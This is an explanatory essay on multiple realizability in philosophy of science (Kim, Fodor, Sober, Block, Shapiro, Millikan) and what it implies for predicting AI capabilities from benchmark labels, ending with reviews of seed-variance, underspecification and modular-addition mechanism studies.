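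Some philosophers think that Loewer's modest claim leaves something out. Philip Kitcher gives the example of John Arbuthnot, who discovered in the early eighteenth century that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. A physical account of every conception would imply the totals but make the pattern look like a gigantic coincidence, whereas the biologist R. A. Fisher explained it by natural selection. Loewer agrees that Kitcher has noticed something real, but replies that adding a law of biology can't make a pattern less of a coincidence if physics already implies it. *Autonomy generalised* argues that the independence of thermodynamics from quantum mechanics is a feature of the world, not a result of our cognitive limitations. That position seems compatible with Loewer's, since he objects only to laws that physics leaves unsettled.

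### Whether a law can contain "or"

Fodor and Kim both assumed that a disjunction of unlike states can't appear in a law. Sober questions this assumption by citing the law that water at a certain pressure boils if the surrounding temperature is above 100°C, which amounts to saying that it boils at 101°C, or at 102°C, and so on. One could answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while the realizers of pain produce their effects in different ways. Sober grants the difference but doesn't see why it prevents a statement from being a law. "Disjunctive" has a clear meaning for sentences, and we can often state the same fact with or without "or".

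He also defends the kind of explanation that Fodor rejected. Suppose P has only the realizers A₁ and A₂, and Q has only the realizers B₁ and B₂. Then:

1. It is a law that A₁ leads to B₁, and it is a law that A₂ leads to B₂.
2. So whatever has A₁ or A₂ will have B₁ or B₂.
3. Something has P if and only if it has A₁ or A₂, and it has Q if and only if it has B₁ or B₂.
4. So whatever has P will have Q.

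Fodor thinks this derivation doesn't explain why the last line is a law, because the second and third lines contain disjunctions and so are not laws. Sober no longer finds it mysterious once he has read the derivation. If he is right, "models that can add short numbers can add long ones" could be a law even if models add by different mechanisms, provided that the first line is true of every mechanism, meaning that each one also succeeds on long sums. The first line is false of a mechanism that relies on familiar short patterns.

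Sober and Fodor also disagree about confirmation. Fodor held that evidence can support a claim about pain without supporting the matching claim about its realizers, even though pain and its realizers always occur together, because confirmation depends on the terms we use. Sober replies that once we know the two claims are equivalent, any probabilistic theory that takes this knowledge into account has to treat them alike. On his view, an evaluator who learns that every model labeled "can add" either carries digits or matches patterns can't forecast better results for models that "can add" than for models that "carry or match".

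Many higher-level generalizations are only probable, and for these Sober gives a formula:

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) Pr(A₂ | P)

The probability of Q given P is an average of the probabilities for the two realizers, weighted by how common each one is. In his example, if some cigarettes contain one carcinogen and the rest contain a more dangerous one, the cancer rate for smokers depends on the mixture of cigarettes they smoke. In a footnote he adds that if laws must hold equally at all times, a probability of this kind probably isn't a law.

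The same formula applies to the arithmetic example, where carrying succeeds on 95% of eight-digit sums and pattern matching on 10%. If 80% of this year's labeled models carry, the average success rate is 78%. If only 30% of next year's do, it falls to 35.5%, even though neither mechanism got worse. The 78% figure was correct for this year's models, but it described that population rather than the ability to add.

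### What a more general explanation gains

Putnam argued that higher-level explanations are better because they are more general. In his example, a board has a square hole one inch on a side and a round hole one inch across. A cubical peg 15/16 inch on a side will go through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam thought the sizes and shapes explain this, and that a description of the molecules would be a "terrible" explanation or none at all. The explanation by size and shape also covers pegs of other materials.

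Sober agrees that the general explanation brings similar cases together, but he thinks the molecular one has depth. He thinks no objective rule makes either one better, and which one we want depends on our purposes. In his smoking example, if different carcinogens cause different tumors that respond to different treatments, an oncologist would want to know more than that the patient smoked. Similarly, "it can add" may be enough explanation for a shopkeeper whose totals came out right, but a developer who wants to repair a model's errors needs to know how it adds.

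Generality has a different role when we are deciding what to believe. Sober notes that if two theories fit the data about equally well, we can often expect the more unified one to predict better. Suppose that in a fairly small sample from a new task, carriers succeed 81% of the time and pattern matchers 79%. The difference may well be noise, so an evaluator would probably predict better by using one rate for every model with the label. If the rates were 95% and 10%, a single rate would fit the data badly and lose that advantage. Whether to group models under a label is therefore partly a statistical question, and the answer can differ between tasks.

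### Sharing some causal powers

Kim's causal argument requires instances of pain with different realizers to belong to different kinds. McClamrock says this could mean either that some way of classifying things by their causal powers separates the instances, or that every such classification does. He thinks Kim's premises support at most the weaker claim, but Kim needs the stronger one to conclude that pain is not a causal kind.

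McClamrock argues that the strong reading is false. A classification of orbiting bodies uses their mass, position and movement and ignores their chemistry and whether anything lives on them. Two planets can belong to the same kind in this classification even though their complete causal powers differ. The power they share is a more abstract description of what the matter in each planet already does, so no new power has to emerge.

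McClamrock's more complicated example is a variable in a running program. It takes different values, moves between memory locations, and may be compressed at one moment and uncompressed at another. The only feature that its physical states typically share, and that the states of other variables lack, is their role in the program. The same processor operation can also play different roles, recording the carry digit in a sum at one moment and adding a letter to a line of text at another. McClamrock accepts that jadeite and nephrite may form no interesting causal kind, but he considers jade a poor model for the properties that sciences study.

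If McClamrock is right, a model that adds by carrying digits and a model that adds by matching patterns can belong to the same kind for some purposes. But classifying planets as orbiting bodies would not help predict which ones contain iron. Block gives a similar example from computing. A glitch in a program causes the same error on every machine that runs it, but a description of the program would not account for errors caused by vibration. Likewise, a label that groups models by their answers to short sums may leave out whatever determines how they respond to compression.

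Whether two mechanisms count as different can also depend on how much detail we use to describe them. Bermúdez and Cahen (2020) agree with Fodor that mental events don't match individual patterns of neural activity. They suggest coarser neural properties instead, such as the average firing rate of a population of neurons, and argue that these favor reduction. If they are right, brains that differ in fine detail could share a realizer. Two neural networks with different weights might also share some coarser internal property, and a label based on it would have more predictive value than we would expect from comparing their weights.

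Lenny Clapp proposed a condition for when a disjunctive predicate picks out a real property. *The Subset View of Realization* lists his 2001 account with those of Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson as defenses of the "subset view". Ronald Endicott's *Multiple Realizability* describes Shoemaker's version, in which a realized property's causal powers are a subset of its realizer's. Applied to a disjunction, the idea is that "A or B" can name a real property if A and B share some causal powers, and that the property consists in having those powers. This would exclude Sober's joke property "pineapple or prime number", since numbers don't cause anything.

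A simplified example, with one power for each kind of task, shows what follows for capability labels:

Powers of carrying = {solve short sums, solve long sums}

Powers of pattern matching = {solve short sums, solve familiar word problems}

Shared powers = {solve short sums}

By this test, "carries or matches" picks out a real property, the power to solve short sums, but that property doesn't include the power to solve long sums. The test may also be too easy to pass. A feather and a piano share the power to press down on a scale, so "feather or piano" passes, yet we can learn little about pianos by studying feathers.

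### From a legitimate label to a particular prediction

Block's example of dormitive drugs shows that one of the three claims about a label can be false when the other two are true. "Dormitive" is a good concept, and it supports some generalizations, for example that people who have just taken a dormitive drug shouldn't drive, whichever drug it is. But a cancer risk found in one such drug may not exist in another.

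The label "can add four-digit numbers" works in the same way. It has a clear meaning, is true of both models in the arithmetic example, and supports the generalization that a model with the label will solve most new short sums of the kind on the test. But one of the two models will solve most eight-digit sums and the other will solve few. So neither the label's legitimacy nor the generalization about short sums implies that a model will solve most long ones.

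An evaluator might try to avoid this by giving the label a broader meaning, so that a model counts as able to add only if it can add numbers of any reasonable length. The prediction about eight-digit sums then follows from the label. But a score on short sums, which was good evidence for the narrow label, is much weaker evidence for the broad one, because a pattern matcher could earn the same score. Changing the definition doesn't give the evaluator any more evidence about long sums.

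An argument by the philosopher Donald Davidson, which Block cites, gives some support to Reynolds's view that projectibility belongs to specific inferences. The argument is that even "grue" can be projectible when it is paired with the right predicate. Let 2000 be the cut-off date in the definition of "grue", and let an "emerire" be an emerald if discovered before 2000 and a sapphire otherwise. "All emeralds are grue" is a bad hypothesis, but "all emerires are grue" is arguably a good one, since it says that the emeralds will be green and the sapphires blue. Block takes this as some reason to think that projectibility belongs to whole hypotheses rather than to single properties.

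## Constraints, selection and common origin as reasons to expect similar behaviour

An evaluator who sees A-type models succeed at a new task learns something about B-type models only if something connects the two types. Philosophers have suggested three connections: there may be few ways to build anything that does the job, the same kind of selection may have shaped both types, or both may come from a common source. Each connection supports some predictions better than others, and an evaluator can look for each in AI models. As with the replies to Kim, the applications to AI are inferences.

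### Few ways to do a job

Block's Disney Principle is that natural law limits the ways of doing a given job. He named it after films in which teacups think and talk, because in the real world anything that thinks needs more structure than a teacup. The limits are loose for simple functions. An "and gate", a device that is on only when both of its inputs are on, could be made of electronic parts, mechanical parts or even cats, mice and cheese. Block suspects that the limits are much tighter for a function such as thinking.

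Block guesses that a thinker probably can't consist entirely of liquid or gas, which seem too formless to support the structure that thought requires. There could also be more abstract limits on what can think. When Block was writing in the 1990s, theories of thinking were either classical, holding that the mind applies explicit rules as a digital computer does, or connectionist, holding that it is a network whose connections change strength with experience. If every possible thinker must work in one of these two ways, thinkers made of very different materials would still share principles of operation.

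A defender of Kim could reply that a short list of realizers may be as heterogeneous as a long one. Block answers that a constraint makes the remaining realizers alike, since they all satisfy it. He admits that "not being a gas" is an uninteresting similarity and uses it only as a stand-in for constraints that scientists may discover. He also concedes that nobody knows how strong these constraints are, and so nobody knows how far Kim is wrong.

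Arithmetic shows how a harder task can limit the methods a model could use to solve it. There are 10,000 whole numbers with up to four digits, which gives 100 million ordered pairs to add, and a large model could conceivably store many of the answers. With up to eight digits there are 10¹⁶ pairs, far too many to store. A high score on randomly chosen eight-digit sums rules out a stored table of answers, but it doesn't prove that the model carries digits in the usual way. The model might instead split long numbers into familiar chunks and join the results.

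Constraints are a reason to expect similar behaviour from AI models when a task has few workable solutions. An evaluator can test for this by trying to build or train a model that earns the same score through a shortcut. If that is easy, the score does little to narrow down the mechanism. If many attempts fail, she has some evidence of a tight constraint, though only against the shortcuts she thought of. Knowing whether separately trained models tend to develop the same mechanism would also help. Even two workable solutions can be too many for a forecast. In addition, for example, carrying and pattern matching lead to opposite predictions about eight-digit sums.

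### What selection favours and what it leaves free

Block's second source of similarity is selection, in a broad sense that includes learning and deliberate design. Eyes have evolved more than once. Children taught fractions in different ways end up with much the same understanding. Pens work on various principles, but all are made of materials that their ink doesn't dissolve.

Block thinks these processes produce only shallow similarities on their own, which is why there is no deep science of pens. Deeper similarities arise when natural law limits what selection can produce. An eye has to bring light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information the light carries, and only some materials are transparent enough for that. We can therefore expect unrelated eyes to have similar general designs and somewhat similar materials. Block expects materials and mechanisms to vary more than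 design, because selection acts on how well the eye works.

He uses this idea to distinguish two kinds of property. *D properties* (for "design" and "Disney") result from selection, learning or design working within natural limits. *Realization properties* result from the peculiarities of a particular mechanism.

His main example of a D property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Someone who enjoys an unfamiliar fruit will probably choose a similar one next, and is less likely to choose one that seems very different. Shepard found that the probability of extending a response from one stimulus to another falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance *d* between them:

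P ≈ e^(−kd)

Here *k* sets how quickly the probability falls. If the probability halves over one unit of distance, it drops to a quarter over two. Shepard found this pattern in data on how pigeons perceive colour and how people perceive Morse code. He also showed that, under simple assumptions about a creature's needs and environment, a good engineer would build the creature to follow this curve. Block concludes that we should expect the next evolved creature, and even an all-purpose artificial intelligence, to follow it too.

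Block's examples of realization properties are much odder. During the Second World War, some pilots in unpressurized planes felt pain from old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. Some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the missing hand when something touches their cheek, because the brain areas that receive signals from the hand and the cheek are adjacent. Evolution very probably didn't select for either effect, so a creature whose nervous system worked differently probably wouldn't have them. He allows that it might, since there may be few ways to make a creature that feels pain.

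These examples support his view that whether something is a kind depends on what one wants to predict. Perception is a good basis for predicting how creatures generalize from one stimulus to another, but a poor one for predicting where an amputee will feel a missing hand. On this view, Kim is wrong to deny that perception can be both multiply realized and a scientific kind, but he is probably right that there is no science of all possible perception. Even jade supports a little projection. Jadeite and nephrite look alike enough to share a name, and there are limits on how to make something with that appearance, so they probably have some other similarities.

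It is often hard to know what selection favoured. Block uses pain to show how easily one can invent an evolutionary explanation for a trait and then an equally plausible one for its opposite. Pain's tendency to distract us seems useful because attending to an injury helps us deal with it. But a person running from a bear would do better to ignore a sprained ankle, and people constantly shift their legs to relieve discomfort without paying attention to it. Many mental regularities may be by-products that evolution never selected for. The Disney Principle still applies to them, because natural law may make them hard to avoid.

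AI developers have an advantage over biologists here because they can record what they rewarded during training. An evaluator predicting performance on eight-digit sums can check whether training rewarded both types of model for correct answers to long sums. If it did, she has a reason to expect similar success despite their different mechanisms. If training included only short sums, performance on long ones is a by-product and may well depend on the mechanism. She should also check what training actually rewarded, which may be less than the developers intended. For example, if a program checks only the final total, training doesn't reward sound working, so there is little reason to predict that the model's written steps will be correct.

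*The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It* (Godman 2014) argues that selection supports too few predictions to make a group of things a scientific kind. Scientists want kinds whose members share many properties, including ones nobody has looked for yet. David Papineau had suggested that selection explains how the same laws about pain can hold in creatures with different nervous systems. For example, bodily damage causes pain, and pain makes the creature avoid the source of the damage. Godman accepts that selection can explain laws like these, but points out that it gives no reason to expect the creatures' pains to be alike in any other way. Similarly, the wings of birds, bats and insects have little in common beyond their use in flight and a few design constraints.

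This objection matters less to an evaluator who needs only one prediction. If she wants to know whether a model will solve eight-digit sums, it helps to know that its training rewarded solving them, even if she can infer nothing else about the model from that. The objection matters more when she wants to predict something that nobody trained for, such as which abilities the model will keep after compression.

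### Shapiro's dilemma

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that multiple realization is either less common or less interesting than its defenders think. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he begins with corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because the choice of metal makes no difference to how they remove corks. Two realizers are different only if they differ in the properties that enable them to do their job. The dilemma follows:

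1. Two realizers either differ in these causally relevant properties or they don't.
2. If they don't differ, they are not distinct realizations, so there is no multiple realization.
3. If they do differ, they have few causally relevant properties in common, so few laws are true of both.

Shapiro calls the laws that remain in the second case "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. He still thinks grouping unlike things by function can be useful. A biologist can compare the single-lens eye of a human with the compound eye of an insect to find out which features matter for sight.

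In reply, Rosenberg (2001) argues in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* that natural selection makes real differences between realizers overwhelmingly likely. Selection favours structures for their effects on survival and reproduction, so if two structures have the same effects but work differently, it does not favour one over the other. Competition between organisms also keeps creating pressure for new solutions.

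Rosenberg uses genes as an example. Biologists might once have said that all genes consist of DNA, but retroviruses turned out to have genes made of RNA. DNA and RNA are chemically similar, so biologists could still say that heredity depends on nucleic acids. But prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease, pass on their shape without any nucleic acid. He concludes that any generalization linking a function to one type of mechanism is at best true for a time.

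This answers only the half of the dilemma that denies multiple realization. Rosenberg doesn't claim that the different realizers share interesting laws. He argues that Shapiro's use for functional groupings is not enough to rescue the sciences that rely on them, because a category such as "eye" explains nothing if it only groups things for biologists to explain. He thinks sciences such as psychology will need a new account of how they explain things without laws of their own. His reply gives evaluators little reason to expect reliable generalizations about a capability label.

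Rosenberg also disagrees with Block about complex functions. Block thinks complexity leaves fewer workable designs, whereas Rosenberg expects the realizers of cognition to vary far more than those of digestion or vision. The disagreement depends partly on how many good solutions there are and whether selection can reach them. Rosenberg says different mechanisms will result if at least two solutions are better than their near alternatives and evolution can find both. Block's principle suggests there may be few such solutions, but he doesn't show that there is only one.

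Block and Rosenberg could both be right at different levels of detail. Perhaps every model that reliably adds long numbers needs some way to pass information about carries from one digit to the next, but the components that do this differ from model to model. Block's reasoning would then support a prediction about new long sums, and Rosenberg's would give a reason not to assume that removing the same component has the same effect in every model.

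Shepard's curve is a possible counterexample to the third step of the dilemma, because it is far from dull and seems to hold for both pigeons and people. Shapiro could reply that pigeons and people share an ancestor, so their brains may share the relevant mechanism. The engineering argument gives an independent reason to expect the curve, but it also makes the law look less like an empirical discovery. Block accepts that the example is unusual, since one could work out this law largely by thought.

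Mark Couch raised a related problem in 2004. To show that a function is multiply realized, one has to show both that the mechanisms differ and that the function is the same. Octopus and primate eyes have different pigments and retinas, and they focus light differently. But these differences affect which stimuli the eyes respond to and how quickly, so their functions also differ slightly. Couch observes that when scientists find a difference in mechanism, they usually then look for a difference in function.

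Evaluators could look for such differences in the results they already have. Models A and B both solved 960 of 1,000 short sums, but they may have failed different ones. If A's errors are spread evenly while B's are concentrated in sums with unusual numbers, the models already differ in what they can do, despite their equal totals. If both models failed the same sums, that would be weak evidence of a similar mechanism, since some sums may be harder for any method.

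### Copies and common conditions

One pure sample of diethyl ether is enough to establish the boiling point of all diethyl ether, because every sample has the same molecular structure. Cats share no such essence, but we can still learn a lot about them by studying a few. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, explains this by treating cats as a *historical kind*. The members of a historical kind are alike because some process copied them from one another or from the same models, or because the same continuing environment shaped them. Usually both causes contribute.

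Her most detailed example is a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. The same or similar machines and workers built every Valiant to the same plan from the same materials. Valiants therefore share many properties that the handbook doesn't list. The fenders of a Valiant kept outdoors tend to rust long before the rest of the body. The ball joints may need replacing fairly early, but the engine probably won't burn oil before 100,000 miles.

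Common origin can support predictions about features that selection did not favour, which selection alone can't do. The Valiant's rusty fenders are an example, since presumably nobody designed the car to have them. Godman makes the same point about wings. What a biologist discovers about one moth's wings will probably be true of other moths' wings, including facts unrelated to flight, but much of it will be false of eagles' wings.

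Generalizations about historical kinds have exceptions, because copying is imperfect and environments change. Manx cats, for example, have no tails. For Millikan, such exceptions don't turn a generalization into a coincidence, since there is still a reason most members are alike. The members of most historical kinds vary too much to support a science. There is no science of chairs, but we know roughly what to expect when someone offers to bring us one, because makers copy earlier chairs and fit them to human bodies.

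Millikan is much more doubtful about groups whose members share only a function. If we define a set of mental states by their relations to one another, anything that has those states will obey the laws in the definition, but only because we wouldn't otherwise say it had them. Observing one such creature gives us no reason to expect anything further of another. Biologists can apply mathematical models of economic bargaining to animals, but they can't learn how animals behave by watching a market. Millikan concludes that human psychology, Martian psychology and robot psychology would have to be separate sciences, unless someone had copied the robots' design principles from humans or Martians.

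Her argument works well against the idea that a shared functional definition is enough for projection. She also considers whether selection provides the missing connection, and replies that selection explains why different mechanisms do the same job but gives no reason to expect further similarities. But she doesn't rule out Block's possibility that natural law forces unrelated thinkers to be alike in ways that go beyond the definition. So her claim that no single science could cover all rational beings seems stronger than her argument supports.

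Even members of one historical kind can use different methods. Millikan points out that people multiply in their heads in different ways, depending on which number facts they remember and which strategies come naturally to them. People inherit similar basic goals and ways of learning, but chance experience affects which methods they develop. Two models with the same training data might also learn to add in different ways.

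An evaluator can check whether AI models share a lineage and, if so, what the developers copied. Two versions made from the same trained model both start with its mechanisms, and some of these will probably survive modest further training. That is a reason to expect the versions to respond similarly to compression, even if nobody has tested either. But a new model trained only on an older model's answers may give similar answers by a different mechanism.

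Godman compares biological and cultural inheritance. In the ancestors of four-limbed animals, digits separated during development because the cells between them died. In newts and salamanders, they separate through differences in growth. Godman argues that when one developmental mechanism replaces another, the related body parts tend to share fewer further features, so a common ancestor supports fewer predictions about them. Cultural traditions are different because people can pass on the same content through speech, writing, gestures or objects. In north-eastern Brazil, for example, people share detailed beliefs about illnesses they attribute to strong emotions. Knowing these beliefs helps an anthropologist predict who will report the illnesses, even if people learned or stored the beliefs differently.

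Training a model on another model's outputs resembles cultural inheritance more than biological inheritance. It gives some reason to expect the new model to repeat the old one's answers, including its characteristic mistakes, on the kinds of problems those outputs covered, but much less reason to expect that disabling a component will affect both models in the same way.

### Properties that occur together

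Richard Boyd described *homeostatic property clusters*, kinds that need not have any single defining property. The properties in a cluster tend to occur together, either because some of them favour the others or because an underlying process maintains them all, but a member may lack some of them. Boyd's main example is a biological species, where interbreeding helps to keep the members similar. Millikan adds that this process works across a gene pool over many generations, rather than within each animal, by limiting which mutations survive.

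Molina Marchese uses clusters to answer the objection that disjunctive properties don't support generalizations. A desire for water is a cluster of sensations, memories, intentions and actions. The brain states that realize it vary between occasions, but the pattern is stable enough to explain why someone opens a can of soda. Molina Marchese proposes that the varied realizers form homeostatic clusters too and therefore count as natural kinds.

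The paper considers the objection that the clusters might be local. Dogs, humans and mollusks could each have their own cluster of states that realize hunger, which would fit Kim's view that each kind of structure needs a separate theory. Molina Marchese replies that a brain changes with its history and surroundings, so the clusters are too variable for a fixed identity between hunger and a physical state, even within one species. This reply may block the reduction of psychology to neuroscience, but it doesn't show that findings about dogs apply to mollusks.

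The proposal also relies heavily on a resemblance between clusters and disjunctions, which is that the members of both can vary while something stays the same. This resemblance isn't enough to support projection. Jadeite and nephrite share many properties, but, as Millikan observes, they have them for different reasons. A list of unlike realizers forms a homeostatic cluster only if something keeps the shared properties together.

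Schooling helps keep arithmetic abilities together in people. Children who learn to add short numbers usually also learn to add long ones, solve word problems and check their answers, so success at one task is a good sign of success at the others. The same abilities may not occur together in models, but an evaluator can look for a process that would keep them together. If developers routinely train models on all four tasks, a good score on one may predict good scores on the rest. The prediction would become less reliable if a developer dropped one of the tasks from training, even if scores on short sums stayed the same.

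### How a shared cause changes the forecast

A common cause can produce the kind of correlation between the two types that the earlier calculation assumed. Suppose the new task is to add numbers written as words, which either mechanism could learn from suitable examples. The evaluator thinks there is a 0.6 chance that both types had the same training data. If they did, there is a 0.5 chance that the data contained enough examples for both types to succeed, and otherwise both fail. If they had different data, each type has an independent 0.5 chance of success.

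The chance that both succeed is then

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4

The chance that both fail is also 0.4, and the chance that only one particular type succeeds is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. These match the earlier figures, so the A-types' success again raises the chance for the B-types from 0.5 to

P(B | A) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

If the A-types fail instead, the chance for the B-types falls to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so a common cause makes failures as informative as successes.

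More generally, let *c* be the probability that a common cause settles the result for both types in this way. Then

P(B | A) = 0.5 + 0.5c

When *c* is 0, the types are independent and Kim's worry applies in full. When *c* is 1, one type's success guarantees the other's, even though their mechanisms differ. Tight constraints, similar training rewards and shared lineage are all reasons to assign *c* a higher value.

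The value of *c* can vary with the prediction, even for the same two types of model. Shared data might make it 0.6 for numbers written as words. It might be only 0.1 for the effect of compression, which may depend more on how each mechanism works. The success of the A-types would then raise the chance for the B-types from 0.5 to 0.55. This is one way to quantify Block's claim that projectibility comes in degrees and depends on the property.

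This example also shows which further evidence would be worth collecting. Models of the same type succeed or fail together here, so testing another hundred A-types would leave the forecast for the B-types at 0.8. Finding out whether the two types had the same training data would move it to 1 or back to 0.5.

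## Training experiments: equal scores and unequal behaviour on new inputs

Equal scores should be most likely to justify equal predictions when two models share their training data, architecture and most of their starting weights. Researchers can check this by training the same model many times and changing only the *random seed*, a number that sets the chance elements of training, such as some of the initial weights and the order of the examples. They then compare the runs on an ordinary test, whose items come from the same source as the training data, and on new kinds of input.

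### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) *fine-tuned* BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, 100 times, each time from the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower task, in this case judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

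On the ordinary test, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which certain shortcuts give wrong answers. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that uses it will answer that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where guessing would score 50%, the runs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Given these averages and a run's ordinary score, a forecaster could hardly do better than predict 19% and would often be wrong by 17 points or more.

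The same 100 runs gave fairly consistent results in five of the six main categories of HANS. For example, nearly all of them inferred from "The senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers, and no run scored above 4% on passives of this type. But the runs differed more on some types of sentence within these five categories. Scores ranged from 14% to 70% on sentences beginning with words such as "unless", where the model should not conclude that the first clause is true.

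McCoy and colleagues, who measured only answers, suggest that training has many equally good solutions and that chance decides which one a run finds. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes some internal evidence for this. Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the runs that did well on the word-overlap pairs and the runs that did badly have weights in separate low-error regions, and that moving the weights directly from one region to the other produces worse models along the way. The two groups therefore differ in their weights as well as in their answers, but this doesn't show what steps either group takes to reach an answer.

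The result also weakens the case for relying on lineage to predict behaviour. All 100 runs started from the same BERT weights and used the same training examples, but how one run handled swapped subjects and objects poorly predicted how another would.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that perform equally well on fresh data from the training source. They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which a shortcut improves performance on the training data. For example, one model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Since the marks helped on the training data, we should expect every run to learn to use them and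 to fail when they are missing. In an underspecified case, the shortcut works no better than the intended method on the training data, so some runs learn one and some the other. BERT's trouble with swapped subjects and objects looks like underspecification, while its trouble with passives looks more like a bias that all the runs share.

To look for underspecification in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard model, 50 times with different seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger model pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, 30 times, varying the seed and how they set the initial weights. They tested both models on ordinary ImageNet images, distorted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

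| Test | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The runs differ more on the new inputs than on the ordinary ones, in some rows about 20 times more. A run's rank on the ordinary test also did not reliably predict its rank on the distorted images. But the absolute differences are much smaller than BERT's. A forecast of 20% accuracy for a new ResNet-50 run on pixelated images would rarely be off by more than five percentage points, so here the ordinary score and the results of earlier runs together support a decent forecast of average accuracy.

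Forecasts for individual images are less reliable. Two ResNet-50 runs with almost equal overall ObjectNet scores disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%.

The medical examples are smaller and more mixed. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, then tested them on photographs from a camera type absent from training. The models' performance varied more on these photographs than on the standard test. Two of the models gave almost equally trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities clearly differed for the fifth. The researchers also compared the accuracy of ten skin-condition classifiers on each of several skin types. The classifiers differed by more than chance would easily explain on only one skin type, and the researchers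 call that result exploratory.

They also repeated the pretraining, which McCoy and colleagues had not done but had guessed might make the runs even more variable. They pretrained a large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. The models' reliance on gender stereotypes varied with the random seed at both stages.

D'Amour and colleagues infer from the eye-disease results that the models process images in systematically different ways. This is plausible, but their evidence is only that the outputs differ. None of these experiments identifies how the models process their inputs, so they can't show that different mechanisms caused the failures rather than, say, one mechanism with slightly different settings.

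### Luck with the test items

Some of the variation in scores between training runs comes from the choice of test questions. If two equally good models take a short test, one will usually score higher because the questions happen to suit it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured this effect by fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but Jordan estimates that only 0.21 points would remain on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The best 15% of runs on one set of questions were only 0.09 points better than average on another set. The larger model's runs did differ in ability, even on questions like those in training, with a standard deviation of 2.24 points, of which an estimated 2.08 would remain.

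Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, applied the same check to a property that accuracy tests don't measure. A model has *certified robustness* on an image if a program can prove that no pixel change smaller than a chosen size will alter the model's answer. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of Mars, then tried to certify each network on 100 images. They stopped training each network when it reached a fixed accuracy, which kept the accuracies close. Accuracy across the digit networks had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. But for one chosen size of pixel change, the program certified an average of 54.3 images per digit network, with a standard deviation of 28.9.

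Le and Cao then split the images into two sets of 50 to test whether a seed that did well on one set also did well on the other. For the digit networks, the correlation between the two sets was at least 0.966 at every size of change. For the frost networks, it ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. They conclude that developers can't count on a seed's advantage carrying over to new data.

The contrast between the frost and digit networks is uncertain. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. At that setting, the number of certified images had a standard deviation of only 5.9 between frost networks, and chance in which images were tested could produce a spread of nearly 5, so there may have been little real advantage to carry over. The digit networks differed by far more than chance could explain, and their differences persisted. Both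 sets of 50 images came from the same test collection, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a new kind of image. Its results show that models with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in robustness, but not what inside the networks causes the difference.

### The clock and the pizza

Connecting equal scores with different mechanisms requires working out how the models get their answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to do this for *modular addition*, in which totals wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 58, with totals starting again from 0 at 59. Many of the networks learned to represent the numbers as points around circles. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways of adding with these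 circles, the *clock* and the *pizza*.

A 12-hour dial makes the steps easier to follow. Neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock method computes 10 + 3 by adding angles:

1. Add 300° and 90° to get 390°.
2. Subtract a full turn, leaving 30°.
3. The number at 30° is 1.

The pizza method uses the point halfway between the two numbers:

1. Write the positions as coordinates. The number 10 is at (0.50, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1).
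2. Average them to get (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle in the direction 15° from the centre.
3. Double the angle to get 30°, which again gives 1.

The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on one line through the centre, at either 15° or 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, because 390° is the same direction as 30°. Each possible total has its own line, and the regions around these lines resemble slices of pizza.

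Both methods give every candidate answer *c* a score and choose the highest. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for *a* + *b* are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

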